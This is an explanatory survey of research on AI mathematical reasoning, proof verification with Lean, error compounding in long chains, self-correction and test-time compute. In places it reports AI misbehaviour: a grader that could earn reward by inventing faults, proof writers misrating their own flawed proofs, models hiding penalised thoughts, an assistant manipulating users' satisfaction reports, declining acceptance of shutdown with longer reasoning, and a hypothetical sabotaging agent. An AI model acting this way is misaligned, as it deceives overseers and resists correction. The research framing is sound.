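Many problems require a proof and have no final number to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to grade complete proofs written in ordinary language. The grader gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. If the mathematicians' score is s and the grader's is s′, the grader's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|.

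The grader could still be rewarded for reporting faults that didn't exist, because its reward depended only on the score. For example, if a proof left out a case and deserved 0.5, the grader could miss the omission, report a nonexistent algebra mistake, and still receive the full reward for a score of 0.5. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a second model that checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. The grader's reward is multiplied by the result of this check, so reporting a nonexistent fault can reduce it to zero. The average quality of the grader's reports, as judged by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

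They then used the grader to train a proof writer, which also has to assess its own proof. If the format is correct, the proof writer's reward is

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-score) × (quality of self-assessment).

A sound proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. A fatally flawed proof earns up to 0.24 if the self-assessment identifies the flaw and 0 if it rates the proof as perfect. Shao and colleagues added this scoring because, without such training, the proof-writing model tended to label its own proofs correct even when the grader could easily find flaws.

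As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find. Shao and colleagues labelled each new proof automatically by having the grader review it many times and the checking model confirm any faults the grader reported. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely, and in spot checks they agreed well with expert judgement.

For the hardest problems, the system kept a pool of at least 64 candidate proofs and reviewed each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones until a proof passed every review, for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians assessed these proofs, so the results are better evidence than an earlier comparison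 with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro that was scored by DeepSeek's own grader.

Passing 64 reviews is weaker evidence than it sounds if one model does all the reviewing. If each review had an independent 10% chance of catching a subtle error, all 64 would miss it only about 0.1% of the time, but they will all miss it if the model never notices errors of that kind. Mathematicians can find such blind spots in contest proofs because they understand the problems well, but this is harder with open research questions.

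### What Lean can and cannot guarantee

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the writer can call the numbers 2k and 2m, where k and m are whole numbers. Lean then shows that the writer still has to find a whole number j such that 2k + 2m = 2j. Lean accepts k + m for j but rejects k × m. A small core program called the kernel checks the finished proof.

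Lean's feedback shows exactly whether each step is valid, but not whether it makes progress toward a proof. For example, a model could rewrite a + b as b + a and back again forever, and every step would be valid.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines reinforcement learning with Lean. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a language model first translated about a million problems into Lean statements. For an especially hard problem, AlphaProof runs another round of reinforcement learning on that problem and its variants. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 Olympiad. Later systems have done better, with AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solving all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam in Lean.

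*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* concludes that kernel-checked proofs completely eliminate hallucination. This is reasonable for the proof itself, because if the kernel works correctly and the proof contains no extra assumptions, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and definitions. But Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question.

Errors in a translation can be easy to miss. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. If someone asks whether a − b can ever be negative, and the translator declares a and b to be natural numbers, Lean will accept a proof that it can't, although it can for integers. A translation may also include conditions that nothing satisfies. For example, Lean will accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7, because there are no such primes.

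Such mistakes matter less in training than in use. A model can learn from proving a mistranslated statement because it is still a formal problem, although very easy ones waste effort. The mistakes do harm when someone presents the proof as an answer to the original question. A person can often prevent this by reading the formal statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. This check is harder in research mathematics, where a statement may depend on many layers of specialised definitions.

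### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI published mathematical results from an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the collection contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem in theoretical computer science.

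OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean versions of "many" of the proofs, without giving a number, and said more would follow. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* confirms that some manuscripts had no Lean version and reports that OpenAI acknowledged these could contain errors. Nobody had independently verified the claims at the time of the release. OpenAI had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the results, but the group had not endorsed them.

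The collection therefore contains two kinds of result with very different levels of support.

| Result | Is the proof valid? | Does it prove what the manuscript claims? |
|---|---|---|
| With a complete Lean proof | Yes, given Lean's axioms and definitions | A mathematician has to compare the formal statement with the claim |
| Without one | Mathematicians have to check the argument | Mathematicians have to check this too |

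Checking matters more when a model attempts thousands of problems. Suppose, for illustration, that a model correctly solves 300 out of 4,000 and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 5% of the others. Then 185 of its convincing proofs, or 38%, would be wrong. OpenAI may have filtered its results much better than this, but a reader can't tell from a polished manuscript alone. Lean would reject all 185 wrong proofs if the formal statements were right.

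### How much strong results show about the steps

Outcome rewards alone have produced very strong reasoners, so one could argue that the steps hardly matter. R1-Zero got no rewards for individual steps and still beat the average human competitor on the AIME. Shao and colleagues say that models trained this way have saturated contests such as the AIME, which mainly test final answers.

Outcome rewards also have an advantage over step grading, because they let a model try a wrong approach, correct the error and start again without being penalised. A mathematician's rough work is full of wrong turns, and a grader that penalised each one would discourage the writer from trying ideas. During training, R1-Zero began to write "wait" much more often as it reconsidered its work.

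The reply is convincing about capability, though "alone" slightly overstates the case. R1-Zero started from a model already trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, including web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues also think the starting model's ability was essential.

A model can reach the right answer through steps that are invalid or that people didn't intend. Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and accept flawed ones as correct. When Uesato and colleagues added final-answer training to a model that had learned from human solutions, wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, but the steps didn't improve. The share of right answers with a faulty step went from 11.4% to 12.1%, a rise too small to be statistically significant.

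Readability doesn't follow automatically from right answers. R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. For R1, Guo and colleagues added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. (Penalising a model for the content of its thoughts carries a further risk, since it may learn to hide them.)

How much flawed steps matter depends on what the reasoning is for. Someone who asks for the factors of a large number can check them by multiplication and ignore the working, but a student or a mathematician relying on a proof needs every step to be sound. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. They expect outcome rewards to work unusually well in mathematics, because wrong steps tend to produce wrong answers.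 In other tasks, an unwanted step may improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

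## Long reasoning without an outside check

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token has some chance of taking it outside the set of reasonable answers. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, concludes in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with length. If every step has an independent probability e of a fatal error, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability

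(1 − e)^n.

To find the length at which success falls to one half, set this equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e).

The chance of success falls to half after about 69 steps if the fatal error rate per step, e, is 0.01, and after about 693 if e is 0.001. DeepSeek's R1-0528, which averaged 23,000 tokens per competition question, would need a fatal error rate of about 1 in 33,000 tokens to succeed half the time.

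*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws an optimistic conclusion from the same formula. Raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a short test, but it makes the achievable chain ten times longer.

LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption". *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. The algebra is correct if all three hold, so the dispute is about whether they describe real models.

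### What repair changes

The third assumption matters most for long chains. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a line of reasoning is either right or wrong after each step, and that a right one goes wrong with probability 0.01 per step. If errors are never repaired, the probability that it is still right after 500 steps is 0.99^500, which is under 1%.

If a correct chain goes wrong with probability 0.01 per step and the model repairs a wrong one with probability 0.1 per step, the share of correct chains, q, eventually settles at a level that doesn't depend on chain length. At that level, as many chains go wrong at each step as recover, so 0.01q = 0.1(1 − q), and q = 0.1/0.11, or about 91%.

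Self-checking can also introduce errors. If it leads the model to abandon a right state with probability 0.05 per step, right states become wrong at a total rate of 0.06 per step, and the long-run share of right states falls to 0.1/0.16, or about 63%.

| | Right after 10 steps | Right after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 90% | 0.7% |
| Checking that only repairs | 94% | 91% |
| Checking that repairs and spoils | 69% | 63% |

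The careless checker does worse than no checking on chains of up to about 46 steps and better on longer ones, so whether the same habit helps or hurts could depend on the length of the problem.

A model can't repair mistakes it never detects. If a tenth of the errors are of this kind, they occur at a rate of 0.001 per step. The chance of avoiding them all still declines exponentially, but more slowly than without repair, halving every 693 steps.

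### Whether every token matters

Most tokens in an argument can't ruin it. Swapping "therefore" for "so" changes nothing, while a dropped minus sign may change everything. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, split the n tokens of a text into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or general knowledge, and the rest, which nearby words largely determine. They propose

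P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k (1 − e_non)^(n − k),

where e_key and e_non are the two error rates. They argue that e_non approaches zero as context builds up and that k grows more slowly than n, because even a book-length argument involves a limited number of important decisions.

How fast k grows matters a great deal. The figures below assume that key tokens fail 1% of the time and other tokens never fail.

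| Number of key tokens | Success over 1,000 tokens | Success over 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 9% of all tokens | 40% | 0.01% |
| The square root of n | 73% | 37% |
| 50, whatever the length | 61% | 61% |

There is little evidence that k grows more slowly than n. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement by Fang and colleagues that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, and describe this share as small and stable. But a stable share means that k grows in proportion to n, as in the first row, so success still declines exponentially, halving about every 766 tokens instead of every 69. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize slower growth, but acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

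They also expect errors to cluster. A mistake on a key token can commit the model to a wrong line of reasoning, which it then continues fluently and consistently. The errors are not independent in that case, but this doesn't help a reader much, because the later text shows no sign of trouble.

Gan, Liao and Liu (2025), in *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking*, reach a more pessimistic result. They treat each written step r_l as an imperfect expression of an underlying thought t_l. The information lost at that step is H(t_l | r_l), the uncertainty that remains about the thought once the step is known. They define snowball errors as the sum of these losses. They use Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, to show that the average loss so far sets a minimum on the chance of an error at the next step. This minimum rises along the chain if the total loss grows faster than linearly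 with the number of steps.

To test this, they ran three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, the set of primary-school problems, and estimated how much information each response shared, per token, with the reference answer. The estimate fell almost exponentially as responses got longer, and so did the quality scores from a reward model, though less regularly. This is indirect evidence about compounding, because the test compares whole responses of different lengths and doesn't follow individual errors from step to step.

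The theory also assumes part of what it is meant to explain. The bound requires the information shared between thought and text to decrease from step to step. For convenience, Gan and colleagues assume that the chance of a correct step l is at most λ exp(−l), for some constant λ. Multiplied over L steps, this caps the chance of success at λ^L exp(−L(L + 1)/2), which eventually falls much faster than LeCun's formula. If λ were large enough to make the first ten steps certain, a 15-step solution would succeed at most about three times in ten million. Gan and colleagues say their later results hold under a weaker assumption, but the exponential one can't describe models that solve problems in hundreds of steps.

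### Models that see their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues measured how the error rate itself changes, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. In the main experiment, the model had to write the new total immediately, without reasoning.

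All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first step. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Models became less accurate as the task went on, even though the scoring gave credit for a correct addition to a wrong total. If the error rate had been constant, it would have taken a rate of about 4.5% per turn for half the runs to contain a mistake by turn 15.

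Models might do worse in later turns because they handle long contexts badly, whatever the contents, or because they err more after seeing their own errors. To test these explanations separately, Sinha and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns and measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models did worse than at the start even when the record was fully correct, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, which the researchers call self-conditioning.

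Some models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct record, but they also got worse as the number of planted errors increased. This may be because a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. The drift resembles that of a cloned driving policy, whose total error grows, in the worst case, with the square of the task's length. Where self-conditioning occurs, success falls faster than it would at a constant error rate.

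Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning was involved in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop. These estimates are much less certain than the experimental results, because deciding whether a step was wrong often takes judgement.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on behaved differently. They were about as accurate at turn 100 after a record of only wrong answers as after a correct record. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of the likely continuation. Their reasoning from earlier turns was also no longer in the context, and what they wrote at each turn didn't refer to their earlier answers.

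The second explanation limits what we can conclude about long reasoning from the experiment, which planted mistakes in previous answers, not in the chain of thought the model was still writing. A model may be able to disregard an old answer and still build on a false statement from two paragraphs earlier in its current reasoning. Self-conditioning persisted when ordinary models were prompted to write out their reasoning.

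Removing old turns from the context helped ordinary models too. This works here because the next step needs only the latest total, but in a long proof, the lemmas that later steps depend on have to stay in the context.

Asking models to recheck the total at each turn helped much less. Gemma 3 models improved at first, then ran out of context because the checks were so long. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

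### Asking a model to review its answer

Earlier research on self-correction had found the same weakness in a simpler setting. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked a model to answer a question, review its answer, and then answer again using the review. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. For the last column, the experimenters stopped the process as soon as the answer was right.

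| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopped when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

When the models reviewed their own answers without outside help, every result got worse. GPT-3.5 mostly kept its answers on GSM8K, but when it changed one, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't properly judge whether their reasoning was correct.

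High initial accuracy makes this harder to overcome. GPT-4 had only 4.5 points left to gain on GSM8K, while spoiling just 5% of its right answers would cost 4.8 points. (Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 200 questions per set, so a difference of one point is only two questions.)

The last column overstates the models' performance because it uses the correct answer to prevent them from changing right answers to wrong ones. On a multiple-choice test, a model told that its answer was wrong can also eliminate that option and guess again.

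Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by choosing tasks with many possible answers. The tasks were Game of 24 (combining four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24), colouring the points of a graph so that no two connected points share a colour, and planning how to rearrange blocks. Programs can check answers to all three exactly. GPT-4 proposed a solution, a checker reviewed it, and GPT-4 tried again with the whole history in its prompt, for up to 15 rounds.

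When GPT-4 checked its own answers, performance fell in almost every task, largely because it rejected many correct ones. When a program checked them instead, performance rose substantially. More detailed feedback from the program often made little difference. Most of the gain remained even when GPT-4 got no feedback and the system just repeated the original question until the program accepted an answer.

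The checker therefore helped mainly by identifying a correct solution and ending the search. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of being right, a perfect checker would find a correct answer within 15 attempts about 96% of the time, even if GPT-4's failed attempts did nothing to improve later ones. This works only if the attempts differ enough from one another and an exact checker is available.

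Stechly and colleagues also question a common argument for self-checking, that verifying a solution is easier than finding one. This is true of many problems when a computer program solves them, but it need not be true for a language model, whose ability may depend more on what it has seen in training than on how much computation a task requires.

### Reflection in models trained to reason

These general-purpose models predate the wide use of reinforcement learning for reasoning. Later models, such as R1-Zero, learned during training to recheck their work, so the older failures are not conclusive evidence of what the newer models can do.

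In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. For each model, they collected 3,427 chains of thought and used another language model to find where each candidate answer appeared. People judged 94% of a sample of these extractions correct. Kang and colleagues counted everything after the first candidate answer as reflection.

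More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Reflection did at least raise accuracy, unlike in the 2023 experiments. The 90% figure is less bad than it sounds, because reflection should leave right answers unchanged. The share of wrong answers that reflection corrects is more informative. For example, if 75% of first answers are right and reflection adds 2.5 percentage points, it corrects a net 10% of the wrong answers.

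The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where a second look should have been more useful.

In a further experiment, Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on chains of thought cut off after one to six candidate answers. The training set for each cutoff contained the same number of tokens. Training on the longest chains gave an accuracy about 4 points higher than training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and later corrections for only 0.3. Examples of reflection evidently improved the models' problem solving more than their ability to fix mistakes. However, the models were trained by imitation, so the experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning would have taught them.

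Their definition of reflection excludes corrections a model makes before its first answer, which may be most of the useful ones. *FoE* (2026), short for "forest of errors", classifies what reasoning models do when they reflect on an error. In the first solution, 67.1% of cases were true corrections and 32.4% were fake ones, which only appear to fix the error. In later solutions, fake corrections and refusals to correct were the most common.

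Checking after the answer also achieved little in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025). DeepSeek-R1's post-answer checking rescued only five failed answers, and in all five it changed the formatting, not the logic. The paper also tested cutting off the reasoning after a first wrong answer and prompting the model to explain why it failed, consider alternatives and change its strategy. This improved correction, so the models had some ability to correct their answers but didn't use it unprompted.

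*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) had models answer from their first reasoning step alone, and found that when this answer was wrong, the final answer was also likely to be wrong. A bad first step may cause the later failure, or a hard problem may cause both. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) raises a similar difficulty about apparent moments of insight, since a model that changes direction and then answers correctly might be drawing on general competence or memorisation instead of insight.

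Training models directly on checking can make them much better at checking their own work. The Olympiad results of Shao and colleagues' proof system are good evidence that a trained checker can help without outside information during use. The checker did receive outside information during training, though, because mathematicians supplied the first grades.

### Rereading and finding something out

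A model can check its own answer in several ways, some more reliable than others. Suppose it has concluded that x = 2 solves x² − 5x + 6 = 0. If it rereads its derivation, whatever misled it the first time may mislead it again. It can also substitute 2 into the equation and get 4 − 10 + 6 = 0. This check uses no outside information either, but it is stronger because a slip in the derivation is unlikely to produce a number that satisfies the equation.

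Running code gives a model new information, namely the program's actual output. A model that has miscalculated a long sum can learn the correct total this way. Retrieval adds outside text, which helps when the error is a false belief. If a model misremembers the year a bridge opened, rereading its own reasoning won't correct the mistake, but a reliable document can.

Huang and colleagues make much the same distinction, between feedback from the model's own knowledge and feedback from people, other models, tools or outside sources. According to Stechly and colleagues, the developers of CRITIC, a method in which a model uses tools to criticise its own work, were the first to notice that self-critique can do worse than sound verification.

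Outside information doesn't guarantee a correction either. A document can be wrong or irrelevant. If the model has misread the question, it may write a program that runs correctly but computes the wrong quantity. A second language model may miss the same errors as the first.

### What long successes refute

By 2025, models could already complete much longer chains than the pessimistic version of the argument allowed. Sinha and colleagues gave models a long list of words at once and found the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 handled at most six words. With reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 handled more than 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

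If GPT-5 had made an unrepaired error on 1% of steps, it would have succeeded on a list that long about three times in ten billion attempts. Language models can therefore have error rates well below 1% per step, recover from their errors, or both. The models that wrote out their reasoning also did far better than those that answered at once, which undermines the view that deliberation is bound to be less reliable than reaction.

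The result is still compatible with (1 − e)^n, because an unrepaired error rate of about 1 in 10,000 steps would also give 80% success over 2,176 steps. Results at a single length can't distinguish a model that rarely errs from one that errs more often and repairs the damage. On longer lists, a constant, unrepaired error rate would reduce success to 64% at twice the length and to about 11% at ten times the length, while with steady repair success would level off.

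Miranda proposes comparing how well the two kinds of curve fit real success rates, but reports no results. The systems it would test include an exact checker such as Lean, so a good fit for the repair model would show that a model can recover with a checker's help, but not that it can recover alone. Software agents' successes on long tasks have the same limitation, because agents can run their code and read the error messages.

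Adding numbers is also an unusually easy test of reasoning, because the method is fixed in advance and each step is simple. Most of the other evidence comes from mathematics problems with known answers, which is also where training works best.

LeCun's arithmetic still applies to any error that the model can't recognise and nobody else checks for. If the model misreads the question, for example, every later step may be valid, and a careful review will find them all consistent with the misreading.

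## Models given more time to think

Users can often set how long a reasoning model deliberates. *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026) lists several examples. OpenAI's reasoning models take an effort setting from none to max, Google's Gemini takes a thinking level, and the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 run at their highest setting unless the user lowers it.

Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses on one problem, and increasing it usually improves accuracy. Wei et al. cite DeepSeek's results for its V4.1-Flash model, in which raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 increased average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens.

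Longer reasoning can improve accuracy partly because it leaves room for checking. *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) shows a small model solving the same problem at two lengths. Both attempts required the square root of 324² + 432². When asked for 512 tokens, the model added the squares wrongly, got 391,600 and answered 625.6. When asked for 3,600 tokens, it got the correct sum of 291,600, checked the root and correctly answered 540. This is a single example, but words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in the model's long answers as in its short ones.

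Extra thinking time seems to help mostly on hard problems. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares low and high effort in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on 160 problems about finding the best explanation. On the 52 problems that people found hardest, high effort raised accuracy from 53.8% to 69.2%, a gain of eight right answers. On the other 108, the model got two fewer right, so the overall gain was six.

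### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. They varied the length in two ways. In the controlled tests, they gave each model a reasoning budget and prompts such as "think harder". In the natural tests, they didn't mention a budget, but collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

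The simplest task describes two objects, such as an apple and an orange, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2, but the prompt also contains irrelevant probabilities or computer code. Another asks for a student's grade based on habits such as study time and sleep. The third consists of logic puzzles in which each clue rules out some arrangements of people and their properties. The table shows how longer reasoning affected three of the nine models.

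| Task | Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant mathematics | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Stable in controlled tests, slightly worse in natural ones | Fell from 70% to 30% in natural tests with five distractors |
| Counting, with irrelevant code (controlled) | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | Improved | Little change |
| Predicting grades, without examples (controlled) | Worse | No clear trend | Worse |
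| Logic puzzles (natural) | Worse | Worse | Worse, with the largest drop |

The models failed in different ways. Claude models became distracted by irrelevant details. They often considered the simple answer partway through, then went back to those details and tried to use them.

OpenAI's models resisted distractors better but overfitted to the framing of a question, answering the familiar problem it resembled instead of the one it posed. One question gives the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models recognised the birthday paradox and applied its complicated solution. o3 did better when the prompt contained more distractors, apparently because the distractors made the paradox harder to recognise.

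In the grade-prediction task, longer reasoning led some models to rely on spurious correlations. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to actual grades. Claude Opus 4 did fairly well at relying on study time when it had no extended reasoning. As its reasoning got longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which are plausible predictors but less accurate ones.

On the logic puzzles, the shortest answers worked through the clues in order. The longest often went through every possible arrangement and expressed doubt about deductions the model had already made.

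A model may write more after it has already gone wrong, so the natural tests don't prove that length caused the errors. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, found a similar pattern when they repeatedly sampled answers from a model until one was under a length limit: tighter limits gave higher accuracy. They suggest that the short answers were on the right track from the start, while the long ones contained mistakes and backtracking. The controlled tests are better evidence of cause because the experimenters chose the budgets, but accuracy declined less consistently in those tests.

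Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, so their results show that inverse scaling can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, the same models stayed accurate as they reasoned for longer. Irrelevant material is common in real prompts, though, for example when a search tool returns documents only loosely related to the question.

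The last set of tests, on safety, included a question about how the model would feel about being unplugged. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 it rose from 72% to 76%, and for R1 it hardly changed. These answers are about a hypothetical situation and may differ from what a model would do. Most of the other safety tests showed flat or noisy trends.

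All nine models date from the first half of 2025. Developers have since released several generations of reasoning models, and the 2025 results can't show whether the newer ones fail in the same way. The code is public, so other researchers can repeat the tests.

### Bias and variance

Two models can be wrong equally often, but one may give the same wrong answer every time while the other gives a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measure this difference in *The Hot Mess of AI* by splitting a model's error into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes between attempts.

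For a multiple-choice question, write each answer as a list with 1 for the option chosen and 0 for the others. Let y be the list for the right answer, f the list for one of the model's answers, and f̄ the average of its lists over many attempts. Using squared distances,

bias² = ‖y − f̄‖²,

variance = average of ‖f − f̄‖²,

error = bias² + variance.

Incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so it is 0 if the model always gives the same wrong answer.

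| Answers | Average for A, B, C, D | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B, B | 0.4, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.2 | 40% |
| A, A, B, C, D | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 60% |

Both models are right 40% of the time, but the second has higher incoherence because its wrong answers are scattered. Hägele and colleagues calculate incoherence for a set of questions by adding up the variances and dividing by the total error. Their main results use a related formula based on the logarithms of the model's probabilities, which gave similar patterns.

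The tests covered science and general knowledge questions, software issues and questions about AI safety. They used at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models.

Hägele and colleagues found higher incoherence on questions that took the models longer. These questions are also harder, so they then compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer half had substantially higher incoherence but similar accuracy. When they raised the reasoning budget instead, accuracy rose and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Extra thinking time therefore doesn't generally cause scattered errors, but an unusually long answer may be a sign that the model is struggling.

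**Difficulty and model size.** Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on all groups of questions. Their incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias shrank faster than variance. The networks learned from the optimiser's path but then had to continue from their own predictions, like a cloned driving policy, so some drift is unsurprising.

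### Objections to the measure

Incoherence can rise even as a model's total error falls, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge. If the first model in the table improved to answer A, A, A, A, B, its error would fall from 1.2 to 0.4 and its variance from 0.48 to 0.32, but its incoherence would double to 80%. When a model only ever gives the right answer or one particular wrong one, its incoherence on that question equals its accuracy. The rise in incoherence on the hardest questions may partly reflect this arithmetic, since larger models also improved fastest there.

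The mix of questions also affects measured incoherence. If a model always gets 95 of 100 easy questions right and always gives the same wrong answers to the other five, its incoherence is 0. If it gets each of 100 hard questions right half the time and otherwise gives one fixed wrong answer, its incoherence is 50%. This difference need not mean that its reasoning goes off track on the hard questions. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* makes a related objection, that the results also fit a hypothesis that doesn't depend on the models. The comparison of long and short answers to the same question is less open to this explanation.

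Based on their results, Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that this conclusion confuses the technical meaning of "incoherence" with the ordinary one, and would be unjustified even if the experiments had come out the other way. Hägele and colleagues' revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

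The objection has merit, because a system can pursue one goal through many different actions. If an agent sabotaged a program in a new way on each run, different tests would fail each time, and the measure would count much of the damage as variance even though the agent's aim never changed.

The tasks were also unlikely to reveal a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives for these tasks matched what people wanted reasonably well. They worry that where objectives don't match, bias would dominate as models become more capable, so they recommend more work on reward hacking and badly specified goals. Tech Policy Press' *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* adds that the measure compares answers with benchmark labels, which are not the same as reality.

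*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that a single number hides failures with different causes and fixes. This seems right, because a misread question, a slip in arithmetic and a change of plan can all produce scattered answers.

### Testing for consistent and inconsistent failure

A majority vote over each model's five answers in the table gives B for the first model, which is wrong, and A for the second, which is right. Repetition helps with scattered errors but makes consistent ones look more certain. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias didn't change. An agent often can't use this method because actions such as deleting a database can't be undone.

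Evaluators also need different tests to find the two kinds of failure. A model that consistently fails on a question will fail on the first attempt, so evaluators learn more from trying new questions than from repeating old ones. If it fails only on an unusual request, repeating ordinary requests will never reveal the failure.

A failure that occurs at random with probability q shows up at least once in n attempts with probability

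1 − (1 − q)^n.

If a model fails on 1% of attempts, 30 attempts have a 26% chance of revealing the failure and 300 have a 95% chance. Thirty attempts without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 10%. Evaluators should also repeat these tests at different reasoning lengths, as Gema and colleagues recommend, because a model that behaves well after a short chain of thought may misbehave after a long one.

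### Setting a length limit

Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked examples, then controlled the length of its reasoning as it wrote, using a method called budget forcing. To shorten the reasoning, they inserted the marker that ends the thinking stage, which made the model answer. To lengthen it, they blocked that marker and added the word "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", then counted again after "Wait" and found three.

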